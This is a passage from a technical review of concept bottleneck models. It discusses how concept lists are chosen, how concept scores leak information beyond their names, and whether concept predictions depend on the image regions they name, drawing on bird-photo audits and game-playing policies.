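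About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. These were predicted correctly only 66% of the time, while the rest stayed at 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this less accurate group. The same amount of noise did much less harm on the animal photographs, where classification accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. Average concept accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which concepts are mispredicted and how much the decision depends on them.

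Raman and colleagues prove an extreme version of this point. Any errors a predictor makes could fall in the worst possible place. Misreading a single state is enough if it then gets the same description as the state it most needs to be distinguished from, even though the average accuracy would hardly change.

### Where the list comes from

The main limit of DRS is that someone has to supply the concept bank. In all five tasks, the researchers built the bank by dividing known variables, such as the positions of the paddle and the ball, at chosen thresholds. Scenes such as a street or a kitchen don't come with a list of known variables.

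DRS also does not detect when the bank lacks an important concept. If the Pong bank left out everything about the ball's velocity, Step 2 would merge frames in which the ball is rising with frames in which it is falling. DRS would never compare those frames, and would return the best choice from an inadequate bank. Measuring Q-distances between the merged frames could reveal the gap if the Q-values come from a network that receives the full observation.

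Labeling is another obstacle, because to decide which concepts to keep, DRS needs values for all of them, including those it will discard. In Pong, 200,000 steps with 228 concepts require about 46 million values. Human annotators could label only a tiny fraction of these, and nobody has reported how well DRS works with so few.

DRS also requires Q-values, which depend on rewards, whereas Wen and colleagues' robot learned from demonstrations without rewards. The ordinary policy in step 1 doesn't have to be very good, though. In MiniGrid, DRS did equally well when that policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

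Designers who don't have a list of variables can ask a language model for candidates. Wen and colleagues did this for the kitchen tasks, allowing only concepts visible in a single picture, and reviewed the proposals by hand. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) uses a language model to pick the features of a robot's scene that matter for an instruction. Both approaches judge relevance from a description of the task and don't measure what happens when a policy confuses two states. A language model could also write the bank for DRS to choose from, but Raman and colleagues tested only banks built from known variables.

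### Letting the method choose the number

In DRS, the designer sets the number of concepts. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) determines the number automatically for image and text classifiers, and doesn't need a list of named concepts to start from. Its candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which in the image experiments supplies 8,192 unnamed features of a fixed image network. The teacher is an ordinary classifier trained on the same network.

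AnyBottle adds one concept at a time. It finds the images on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the current model. It takes the features active in those parts as candidates and adds the one that best explains the remaining difference. The process stops when the model's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, further concepts no longer help, or no candidates or rounds remain. An automated agent then names the selected features. The table shows the results for images, averaged over three runs.

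| Dataset | Classes | Concepts chosen | Accuracy compared with the teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of classes does not reliably predict how many concepts a task needs. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion took 447 concepts, while classifying 102 kinds of flower took 166. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high lesion count to the difficulty of the task and a weak teacher. The features also came from a network trained on general photographs, and adapting them to the lesions reduced the accuracy gap from 12.4 points to 2.2. The number of concepts also depends on when the process stops. For the machines, a looser stopping rule reduced the number from 143 to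 89 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The final classifier can also use fewer concepts for easy images. During training, AnyBottle repeatedly hides all concepts after a random position in the list, so the classifier learns to predict from any number of the first concepts. The classifier needed two concepts to be 90% confident that a picture showed a gorilla, but 14 to be 95% confident about a polar bear. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar aim but orders an existing list of concepts and offers a few fixed lengths.

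AnyBottle and DRS both depend on a model without concepts to determine what is relevant. If that model relies on a shortcut, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong, the selected concepts may preserve it. AnyBottle also can't select a property that is missing from the autoencoder's features, and nobody has systematically checked the names its agent assigns.

Stammer and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other tasks with a suitable teacher, but they tested it only on classification. For a policy, the teacher's outputs could be its scores for each action. But matching those scores wouldn't account for how much a wrong action reduces later reward, so the method might use concepts to resolve harmless disagreements with the teacher and miss a rare one that ends the run. Using Q-values as the teacher's outputs would address part of this problem.

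## Do concept values carry information that their names do not state?

In image classifiers they often do. Such leakage can occur even when the model gets every concept right.

Suppose an agent at the bottom of the screen has to catch a ball, and its bottleneck contains a single yes-or-no concept, "ball is to the left". A slow ball calls for a step and a fast ball for a dash. The concept predictor g gives these scores:

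| Situation | Score | Rounded value | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, fast | 0.95 | yes | dash left |
| Left, slow | 0.85 | yes | step left |
| Right, slow | 0.15 | no | step right |
| Right, fast | 0.05 | no | dash right |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is correct every time. Yet f can learn to dash whenever the score is above 0.9 or below 0.1, and so play perfectly. A person who checks the concept sees "ball is to the left: yes" both before a step and before a dash, and can't tell that speed determined which action f chose. If f received only the rounded value and the four situations were equally common, it would choose the right action half the time.

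Such a gap in the scores can arise even if training on the task does not encourage it. If g receives the difference between two frames, a fast ball may show up more clearly than a slow one, and g's scores for it may be more confident as a result.

### How researchers found the problem

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for leakage on the knee x-rays by cutting the bottleneck from ten concepts to one. Reference models that predicted the severity grade from the true value of a single concept had root mean square errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained bottlenecks with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50.

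The gap was widest for the tenth concept. Predicting from its true value gave an error of 0.80, but a joint bottleneck using only that concept reached 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. That one value must have carried a lot of other information about severity. Models trained sequentially or independently had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, much closer to the reference, which suggested that training g without the task would prevent leakage.

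Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, soon showed that it doesn't. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every picture, so a model given only those values could do no better than 50% accuracy.

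They first trained g to predict the two concepts, without using labels for which digits were odd. Then they fixed g and trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from g's two probabilities. The second network classified 69% of the test images correctly.

This was possible because g's probabilities still varied from picture to picture. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects the picture's general appearance. They measured each picture's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the pictures differ most. This position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy, and it correlated at −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score.

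The researchers also tried meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each picture by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
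| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A network working from the pixels scored 99%. Good accuracy was no evidence that the concepts were relevant, as with Tapli and colleagues' random strings of letters. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the middle column that hard (yes-or-no) values can also carry unintended information. This is leakage in a looser sense, because each value here conveys only which side of the boundary a picture is on. But many such values together can narrow down what the picture looks like, whatever the concepts are called.

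### Why models leak

Joint training minimises L_Y + λL_C, so it favours a leak that lowers the task loss by more than it raises the weighted concept loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. When the ball is to the left, this is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.16 for a score of 0.85. Scores of 0.990 and 0.985 would also separate fast balls from slow ones, but the average loss would be only 0.0025 higher than with 0.990 for both. A flexible f can learn to use a gap that small.

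A leak can also span several concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values can't distinguish them. But g may score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and f can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

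Leaks are more useful when the bottleneck lacks concepts that the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent quantities, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only two. When those two signs disagree, the answer depends on the third, so a model given only their true values can be right at most 75% of the time. Jointly trained bottlenecks were right more than 90% of the time when λ was 0.1 or lower.

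The two named values carried information about the missing sign. Each predicted it with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Even with a complete list, each value predicted the other two signs with an area of about 0.65.

Adding a spare, unnamed unit to capture missing information seems to have worked better than Mahinpei and colleagues conclude, although the named values still carried information beyond their names. They report that the fix doesn't work because the spare unit predicted the missing sign with an area under the ROC curve of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. But an area near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the direction reversed, and an unnamed unit could encode the sign in either direction. If the ± 0.4 is a standard deviation, the spare unit probably picked up the missing sign in most runs. The area for the named values also fell from about 0.75 to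 0.69, close to the level with a complete list.

### What hard values cost

Passing only rounded values to f prevents the most obvious form of leakage, but f then loses any useful information the scores contained. Havasi and colleagues identify two kinds: information that the list of concepts leaves out, such as the speed of the ball, and how concepts depend on each other. For example, "fur" and "scales" rarely occur together, but a g that predicts each concept separately may assign both a substantial probability. An f that receives the probabilities can learn to correct for this, while an f trained on true yes-or-no values can't.

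For the first problem, they add a few unnamed yes-or-no values as extra inputs to f. For the second, they predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions as additional input. They report that, with both changes, hard models become competitive in accuracy with models that leak.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much hard values can reduce accuracy when concepts are missing. They withheld some of the concepts in five image datasets: MPI3D (a robot arm with an object), Shapes3d (the computer-generated scenes described earlier), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the bird photographs and the animal photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three rows are for their own remedy, explained below.

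| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3d | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Hard values, predicted one after another | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Remedy, weak | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Remedy, medium | 46.0 | 32.2 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Remedy, strong | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

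In Shapes3d, the task was to name an object's shape, but the bottleneck had concepts only for its colour and size. With hard values, the model got about 30% right, not much better than guessing among four shapes. The ordinary bottleneck got everything right, so the values named after colour and size must also have carried information about shape.

On the birds, hard values lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, although Almudévar and colleagues had withheld more than half of the attribute groups. The remaining attributes were apparently enough to identify most species. The drop in accuracy from hard values therefore depends on how much the task needs information that the concept list leaves out.

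### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concept values ĉ give about the correct output y beyond what the true values c already give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about y that remains when the true concept values are known, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains when the predicted values are known too. In the ball example, the true value of "ball is to the left" leaves two equally likely actions, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The score identifies the correct one, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit. If the score indicated the right speed only 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

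In practice, both terms have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. In a preliminary test of jointly trained bottlenecks on synthetic data, with 10,000 examples and 1,000 input features, the estimated leakage fell as λ rose, whatever the number of concepts. This matches the loss calculation above, in which a larger λ increases the penalty for every leak.

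The estimate depends heavily on the classifiers. Random forests often gave negative leakage, which is impossible in theory. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A classifier that misses a hidden pattern also makes the leakage look smaller than it is. These experiments all used synthetic data, so they don't establish how well the measure works on real images.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

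Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the way concept bottlenecks are defined. The concept loss rewards a value for containing enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single concept value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

Their remedy adds the missing penalty. During training, it pulls each value towards a fixed target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For a quantity such as the pole's angle, it is three times the true value. The full loss is

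L = L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(ẑⱼ | cⱼ) ),

where zⱼ is the value that the network computes for concept j from the image x, and β and γ are weights. D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it reduces to the squared distance between the network's output and the target, up to a constant factor.

The scores of 0.95 and 0.85 in the ball example correspond to logits of about 2.9 and 1.7. Their squared distances from the target of 3 are about 0.003 and 1.6, so the penalty applies almost entirely to the slow ball's value and pushes it up towards the fast ball's. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, which obscures any small remaining difference.

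To test this, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the concept values reduce uncertainty about properties outside the concept list, beyond what the true concepts already give. In Shapes3d, the ordinary bottleneck's values removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which is irrelevant to the task. With the weak version of the remedy, these figures fell to 2.5% and 0%.

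The weak version still leaks information despite those low scores. The accuracy table shows that it classified every shape correctly from values that should contain only colour and size. The leakage test missed this because it covered background colours and the viewing angle, but not shape. Only the medium and strong versions reduced accuracy to about the level of hard values. A low leakage score is therefore informative only about the properties tested.

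The remedy was also less effective on photographs. Even the strong version reduced the leakage score only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.8% to 2.4% on the birds. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult in more varied datasets. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, propose keeping soft values but computing them by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. They report that the resulting values don't contain leaked information. This might not help in the ball example, though. If slow balls really are harder to see, a good estimate of the network's uncertainty would still differ between fast and slow balls, and f could use that difference.

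### Can leakage be useful?

Removing leakage from a model with an incomplete list of concepts makes the model worse at its task. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept has a part C̄ᵢ, which a person changes when correcting the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ.

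- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain everything in the image X that helps predict the output Y and that the true concepts C leave out.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. What a concept contributes to the output is in the part that a person can change, and is not duplicated elsewhere.

For the ball, this would mean one number for "left" and another for the speed. The single score of 0.85 fails the test because it encodes both. Overwriting it with 1 also erases the speed, which is one way a correction can make the action worse.

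The two conditions aren't enough on their own, because f could still ignore the named part. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training loss, which is the task loss when the true values replace all the predicted concepts:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. Localization is harder to train for directly, but he suggests that networks tend towards it anyway, because using the true values already supplied is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

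He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model received those 22 values plus 500 unnamed ones and trained with the extra loss term. It named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed values. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap fell to 2.0. He takes the overlap of 4.3 as a sign that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the strict one.

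This shows that the named concepts still matter, but not how much of the decision they explain. Five hundred small weights can have more total influence than five large ones, and the unnamed values presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its decisions either. Still, the strict model's decisions depend only on the listed concepts, while the leaky model's may depend on something nobody has named.

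He also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete. He does not dispute that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts or make corrections less effective when conditions change, but he regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

Almudévar and Espinosa Zarlenga largely agree that, with an incomplete list of concepts, a model must either do without useful information or get it through something other than the named concepts. They disagree about which is worse, and the answer depends on what the concepts are for. Leakage that meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions may be acceptable if people mainly want to give the model hints, but it is a serious problem if they need to be sure that a car's braking doesn't depend on anything missing from the list. In the ball example, adding the concept "ball is fast" would avoid the choice.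 Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if f does much better with soft values than with hard ones, the list probably needs other concepts or more precise ones.

### Side channels

A side channel gives f extra information openly, so a designer at least knows that it exists. Zabounidis and colleagues' tag-playing agents had one, and so does Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier with its 500 unnamed values. Havasi and colleagues measure the need for a side channel with a completeness score,

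C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is the share of the available information about the correct output that the named concepts provide. In the ball example, the four equally likely actions amount to 2 bits and the concept supplies 1 of them, so the score is 0.5. Their model can also run with the side channel averaged out. A small network estimates the unnamed values from the named ones, and the prediction then depends only on the named concepts.

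The robot method *HiMaCon* has a different structure. Its network turns the robot's observations into a hidden representation h, from which one branch computes the concepts and another computes the action:

ĉ = q(h), a = π(h).

Training the concept branch also changes the hidden representation h, which may help the robot act well. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that concept labels help a classifier even without a bottleneck. But the action is not computed from the predicted concepts ĉ, so changing one does not affect the action. Accurate concept predictions therefore show only that h contains information about the concepts.

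For this reason, reducing leakage in ĉ wouldn't make *HiMaCon*'s actions easier to explain. A designer who wants the concepts to explain the actions would first have to make the model compute the actions from them.

### Leakage in policies that learn from pixels

As of October 2026, no published study seems to measure leakage directly, the way Makonnen or Almudévar and colleagues do, in a policy trained from pixels. The classifier results can't substitute for such a study, because leakage varies widely between datasets. Even within Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary bottleneck's leakage score ranges from 1.4% on the animals to 28% on MPI3D.

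Grupen's check in Clean Up comes closest to testing for leaked information. Replacing the estimated concept values with true ones lowered the reward slightly. The replacement removes leaked information, which should lower the reward, but it also corrects the concept predictor's mistakes, which should raise it. Leakage could therefore have a larger effect than the small drop suggests. The drop also might not come from leakage at all, since f had trained on estimates and may handle exact values less well.

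Raman and colleagues' Pong policies did better with predicted concepts than with true ones. They may also have benefited from leakage through the unrounded concept scores, but nobody has separated this effect from the other differences between the two experiments.

LICORICE avoids some of the risk of leakage, since the reward never changes g and f mostly receives single categories. But in PixelCartPole the concepts are continuous numbers, so leakage is still possible. Categories can also leak information. In Pong, about a quarter of the concept values were wrong, and if g makes different mistakes in different situations, f can learn to use the pattern of mistakes.

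Simulated games would be a good place to measure leakage, since the program stores the true concept values. One could apply Makonnen and colleagues' formula with an action in place of the class label, but the action would have to come from a strong reference policy that sees the full state. If it came from the tested policy, every concept error that changed the action would count as leakage, because the wrong value would predict that action better than the true one.

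## Do concept predictions respond to the part of the image they name?

In many image classifiers, concept predictions barely respond to the part of the image they name. A bird classifier can predict a curved beak with almost the same confidence after someone blurs the beak, because the rest of the bird is enough to identify the species, which has a curved beak.

This question hardly arises when the input is a list of named numbers, because g can copy them. With an image, training rewards g only for giving the right answer. If two features always appear together in the training images, g can use either one and be equally accurate, so its concept prediction may not depend on the evidence a person would look for.

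Poor grounding can occur without leakage, since g may base even a yes-or-no prediction on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps of influential pixels to raise this problem. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs. Both problems also appeared in independently trained models, so training on the task can't be the only cause. Heat maps are unreliable, however, and later researchers tested grounding more directly by altering the images.

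### What the bird labels record

Most of the evidence comes from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs used throughout this literature. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph for 312 attributes and rated how certain each label was. The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and the tail, so researchers can check where in the image a prediction comes from.

Koh and colleagues label photographs by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. If most pictures of a species show red legs, a picture that doesn't show the legs also has the label "red legs".

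*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raises agreement to 84% but discards nearly half of the pairs. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent, for example because males and females look different. In the rest, the species label lists an attribute the worker didn't see. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

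These labels make concept accuracy hard to interpret. A network that recognised the species and looked up its list of attributes would score 100% on the species labels without examining any attribute. In the audit, a jointly trained bottleneck matched about 95% of the species labels but only 81% of the per-image labels.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy well above 82% on the species labels requires predicting attributes that aren't visible. This claim seems slightly too strong, because some of the disagreements are workers' errors that the majority vote corrected. A network that perfectly identified only the visible attributes could therefore score somewhat above 82%, though probably not 95%.

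### How much the true concepts reveal

The audit also tested classifiers that received only the workers' concept labels for each photograph. They identified the correct species at most 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

Concept models do much better. When trained on the species labels, the joint bottleneck identified 72.6% of the species correctly, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, reached 76.9%. With per-image labels, they reached 58.2% and 67.5%. These results are fairer to compare with the 37.5%, which also used per-image labels.

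Saralajew and colleagues stress that 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit on accuracy. The labels are noisy, and a yes-or-no label for "curved beak" leaves out how curved the beak is, which a network can detect from the image. Having only about 24 training photographs per species may also have limited the classifiers. The extra accuracy still needs an explanation, but some of it may come from legitimate visual detail.

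Part of CEM's advantage comes from information outside its concept scores. A linear classifier trained on the scores alone reached 69.7%, compared with 75.0% for one trained on the lists of numbers. But 69.7% is far above the reference point, so the scores must carry a lot of information about the species.

### Restricting the view to small patches

To find out where this information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. Their networks compute a separate list of features for each concept i at every location (u, v) of the image. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image between those features, zᵢ(u, v), and a learned vector pᵢ that represents the concept:

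sᵢ(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ).

The features at one location in a BagNet depend only on a small square patch of the image, while in an ordinary network such as ResNet50 they can depend on most or all of it. A 33-by-33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the 224-by-224 image. The researchers trained each network on the species-level concept labels alone, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

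| View behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from outside the small area where a local attribute appears. But some of the lost information was probably legitimate evidence for the attributes. A small patch may not show the whole shape of a wing or a pattern that spans several parts, and concept accuracy also fell. Changing the network may also have altered more than the field of view, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measurement.

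The paper notes that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support. This closeness is less striking because the same restricted design reached only 25% when trained on per-image labels. The paper places both results in a "reference band" around 37% but does not give the band's width.

Training the 33-pixel network on concepts and species jointly also added species information to its scores. The accuracy of predicting species from those scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

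The way a model computes its scores can have a similar effect. In an ordinary bottleneck, the score for concept i is

sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ,

where g(x) is the list of image features, wᵢ is the list of weights for the concept, and θᵢ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the picture matches the concept. A longer feature vector can push many concept scores up at once. In a separate experiment with an ordinary bottleneck, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths left concept accuracy almost unchanged but reduced species accuracy from 40% to 3%.

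### The head as a proxy for the body

Even with a small field of view, g can still use the wrong patch. In the 33-pixel network, each score comes from one identifiable patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named body part. They counted only cases in which the concept was present, the model predicted it and the part was visible.

| Part named by the concept | Near the part, species labels | Near the part, per-image labels |
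|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, the network mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This makes sense because a bird's head is a good guide to its species, so it predicts the label for "yellow wing" just as well as the label for "curved beak".

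Per-image labels vary between photographs of the same species, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. The researchers also compared concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly. The chosen patch was closer to the named part than to the other one 57% of the time with per-image labels and 52% with species labels, where chance is 50%.

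### Hiding the named part

An occlusion test works on any image model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred unrelated body parts and random areas. The last two rows below are derived from the differences they report. The two models' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

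| What they blurred | Fall in score, 33-pixel network (−1 to 1) | Fall in score, CEM (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

CEM's concept scores hardly changed when the named part was blurred, and blurring another part had almost the same effect. But blurring the named part changed CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, and a person reading the concept scores would have been unlikely to see why.

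CEM's small drops may understate how much changed inside the model, because its scores are probabilities. A drop from 0.999 to 0.97 looks negligible but halves the logit. But this doesn't explain why unrelated parts mattered as much as the named one.

The 33-pixel network did respond to blurred parts of the image, but often to the wrong parts. Its scores fell by 0.755 on average when the blur covered the head and by only 0.135 when it covered other parts.

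Earlier removal tests gave similar results. In one example from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a picture of a bird, and still gave it 82.7% after the researchers removed the bird's head. They suspect the cause is average pooling, a common step that blends the features from all parts of an image before the network predicts any concept.

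In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn concepts without human labels. They blacked out the area around each visible concept in the bird photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model kept 87% of its original concept score on average, and a model trained with boxes from an object detector kept 90%.

Jeon and colleagues trained their own model to base each concept on matching image patches, and it still kept 79% of its score for a concept when that concept was missing. Their figures imply that its average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68, so it would usually still have reported the missing concept as present.

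### Locality as a formal property

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, had already turned the question into a formal test. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines its value. For "red fruit" this might be the pixels of the fruit. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its answer. They measure this in three ways, each averaged over the concepts:

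- Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept's score that any alteration outside its region can produce. (Despite the name, it is not the leakage discussed earlier.)
- Locality intervention is the largest difference in a concept's score between a picture and any other picture in the dataset with the same true value for that concept.
- Locality masking compares the effect of hiding the concept's own region with the effect of hiding the region of an unrelated concept.

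The masking test measures how much g(x)ⱼ, the prediction for concept j, changes when part of picture x is hidden. Let M(x, j) be x with the region of concept j hidden, and let j′ be an unrelated concept. Hiding the region of j should change the prediction a lot, so |g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ| should be large. Hiding the region of j′ should barely change it, so |g(M(x, j′))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ| should be close to zero.

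Some of the pictures contain triangles and squares in fixed places. Each shape is chosen independently, so the networks can't learn to predict one from another. The networks classified every shape correctly, but changes elsewhere in the picture could still change a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

This test is very demanding because it searches for the most disruptive pattern of pixels, including patterns that would never occur naturally. The same kind of network does better on the masking test, as the first row of the next table shows. In the table, "everyday scenes" are photographs from the COCO collection, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

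| Pictures | Model | Change when hiding the concept's region | Change when hiding an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A well-grounded network should score about 0.5 on the simple shapes. When the shape is hidden, it can only guess between two possibilities, so its answer changes by about half on average.

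On the bird images, the predictions changed by almost the same amount whichever part the researchers hid. The changes were also small, but this is less informative because the average includes concepts that were absent from the image. For example, hiding a brown tail shouldn't make the model report a red one. The audit avoided this problem by testing only concepts marked as present.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make a predictor possible that is accurate but ungrounded. Suppose a model knows some other concepts perfectly, and s clues based on them each predict the target concept with an error of at most α. If each clue appears in at least a share β of the pictures, some predictor can use the clues alone and have an error of at most

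ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and each appear in 30% of the pictures, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. The second term is the chance that no clue appears, assuming the clues occur independently. The theorem establishes that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it, but the bird results suggest that training often finds something similar.

More varied training data should help, because each unusual combination of concepts makes some clue less reliable. In their experiments, models trained on more combinations had lower locality intervention scores.

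### When a co-occurring cue is good evidence

It is sometimes reasonable for a concept prediction to use other parts of the picture. When a bird's tail is out of view, its chest may be the only evidence of the tail's colour, and a birdwatcher would use it too. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some information beyond the concepts can be benign, and cite Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage. But his argument is about what information the concept scores contain, and doesn't establish that it is acceptable to predict "brown tail" from the chest.

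The concept "brown tail" can mean that the bird has a brown tail or that a brown tail is visible in the picture. Recognising the species is a reasonable way to predict the first, but it isn't enough for the second. Species labels fit the first meaning and per-image labels fit the second. People who inspect a model's concepts usually seem to expect them to describe what is visible in the picture.

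Predicting a concept from a co-occurring cue also works only while the two keep occurring together. A model that infers tails from heads will be wrong about birds with unusual tails, and its confidence won't reveal the error. Saralajew and colleagues add, without testing it, that such a model may respond badly when a person corrects the concept, because the label predictor has learned to treat the concept score as evidence of the species.

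### Hiding the key from a policy

Policies trained in simulators avoid one of the bird dataset's problems because the simulator labels each frame separately. But objects in a game often appear in fixed combinations, as the Pong agents showed by relying on the opponent's paddle.

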